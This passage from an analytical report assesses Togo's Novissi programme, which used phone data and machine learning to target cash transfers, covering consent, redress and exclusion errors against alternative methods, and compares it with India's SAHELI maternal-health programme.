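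The researchers used the cards to ask 15 people about phone records, and 11 of them worried mainly about neighbours and spouses, rather than the government, seeing the data. The most common fear was losing control of their money to a spouse. Some also feared shame if others learned they were poor, or jealousy if others learned they were doing well. All 13 people who discussed specific examples approved of using phone data to give cash to the poorest, as long as the results were accurate. Ten of the 13 pointed out ways the data could be misleading. For example, money in a person's account may belong to somebody else.

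These answers suggest that many villagers might have agreed to the system, but they don't count as advance consent because the interviews took place later, from 2021 to 2023. Many participants also initially thought the interviewers worked for Novissi, which may have made their answers more positive. There is no public evidence that villagers helped choose the method. The government promoted the programme on the radio and through community leaders, which informed people but didn't give them a say.

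Rejected applicants got a text message saying that they were not eligible at that time. The score behind a rejection could depend on hundreds of features of the applicant's phone use, so even an official might have struggled to give a useful reason. The government called applicants who needed help with registration, but those calls were not a way to appeal.

Novissi's own complaint route is rated "not checked" because the studies of its targeting examined whom the algorithm missed, not what happened to people who objected. An evaluator should ask the ministry whether a person could review a score, how many people appealed, and how many of them were then paid. The World Bank helped fund the machine-learning research and the payment platform, so people harmed by Novissi might also have been able to complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel.

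### How many of the poorest Novissi missed

Aiken and colleagues compared the algorithm with other ways to choose the same number of people. The table shows each method's exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29% it would have missed. The middle column covers the real programme in the 100 poorest cantons, and the last covers a hypothetical nationwide one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Rural programme | National programme |
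|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Workers in the poorest occupation, farming | 59% | 48% |
| A lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Index of possessions* | 70% | 46% |
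| Ten-question poverty score* | No data | 40% |
| Detailed estimate from household facts* | No data | 37% |

*The government would have needed a household register that it did not have.

In the rural programme, the algorithm outperformed every alternative that Aiken and colleagues could test. For every 100 of the poorest phone users, it found eight more than the prefecture method and 14 more than the canton method, though it still missed more than half of them. Lawson's government could reasonably have defended it as the best tool available in an emergency, but not as an accurate way to identify the poor.

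The study's main result is that the algorithm cut exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing by area. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a recent review, attributes this whole range to the rural programme, but the figures in the table imply a cut of 13–21% there. The 4% comes from the hypothetical national programme. With a good household register, the government would have done better without the algorithm, which made up to 35% more exclusion errors than register-based methods.

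The measure of poverty was itself rough. The phone survey was too short to record what people consumed, so the researchers estimated it from 12 facts about each household. Such estimates explained about 48% of the differences in consumption across the country, and a version designed for rural areas explained only 17% there. Some of the people the algorithm seemed to miss, and some it seemed to find, may not have been among the poorest. By this measure, about three-quarters of those surveyed fell below the international poverty line. There was money for only 29%, so any method would have excluded many poor people.

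The errors in the table also exclude people without access to a phone, who could not receive Novissi payments at all. In a survey from 2018 and 2019, only half of rural people owned a phone (71% of men and 33% of women). Ownership had probably risen by 2020, and people could put their own SIM card in someone else's phone. But if only 60 of the 100 poorest adults in an area could use a phone, an algorithm that found 47% of those 60 would reach 28 people and miss 72.

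Aiken and colleagues found that the algorithm was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. Their check covered only households with phones, so it could not detect the disadvantage of women without phones. Registration excluded other people. Only about 40% of eligible voters tried to register, and 28% of those who tried never succeeded. Those who succeeded needed four attempts on average.

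The results also depended on recent data. When the researchers used a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10–14%. That would have removed most of the advantage over choosing recipients by area, so a government could not train such a model once and rely on it for years.

None of these figures measures whether the cash improved anyone's life. *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) lists a study that estimated the effects of randomised cash transfers in Togo, so evidence of Novissi's effect on people's lives is also "not checked" rather than absent. Even a large benefit from the cash would not prove that AI had chosen the right people, because the same money might have helped others just as much.

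GiveDirectly's payments through Novissi ended in August 2021, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021). The World Bank's *Togo Social Assistance Transformation for Resilience Program* (2023) proposed a $100 million credit for a successor. Sakyi-Danso (2025), writing for a Ghanaian news site in December, described a rollout of cash transfers to 700,000 households in Togo. I have not checked whether the new payments rely on phone records. If Togo now has a good household register, its government can no longer defend the algorithm by saying that nothing better is available.

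### The two verdicts side by side

| Test | SAHELI | Novissi's phone-based payments |
|---|---|---|
| SDG statement | ARMMAN's founder said the work brought India closer to the goals | Togo's digital minister said the goals need digital technology, and cited Novissi |
| What binds the developer | Nothing in the statement; terms of the Google.org grant not checked | Nothing in the statement; a decree calls for open financial records |
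| Forum | ARMMAN could reject the researchers' system; no public evidence found of an outside forum for mothers | Citizens can hold the government to its promises in principle; a forum for rejected applicants not checked |
| Participation | Mothers consented and chose message times; feedback absent in the 2021 trial; no public evidence found of a say in the ranking | Survey respondents consented; no public evidence found of wider consent or of villagers' role in the design |
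| Redress | Free call-back service; no public evidence found of results or appeals | Help with registration; complaint route not checked |
| Outcomes | More listening; weak evidence on supplements; no public evidence found of fewer deaths | Fewer exclusion errors than the feasible alternatives tested, but 53% of the poorest phone users missed; access absent for people without phones; effect on lives not checked |
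| Verdict | Supports a claim about listening, not about maternal deaths; accountability to mothers unproven | Supports a claim about better targeting in an emergency, not about less poverty; accountability to applicants unproven |
| Document that would change the verdict on accountability | A log of mothers' complaints and ARMMAN's answers, with a rule that lets an outsider overrule ARMMAN | The appeal rules, with the number of rejected applicants who appealed and the number who then got paid |
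| Document that would change the verdict on results | A trial that compares SAHELI's calls with the same number of calls in a simple order, and measures health | A study of recipients' lives, with household visits to find the poor people whom the system missed, including those without phones |
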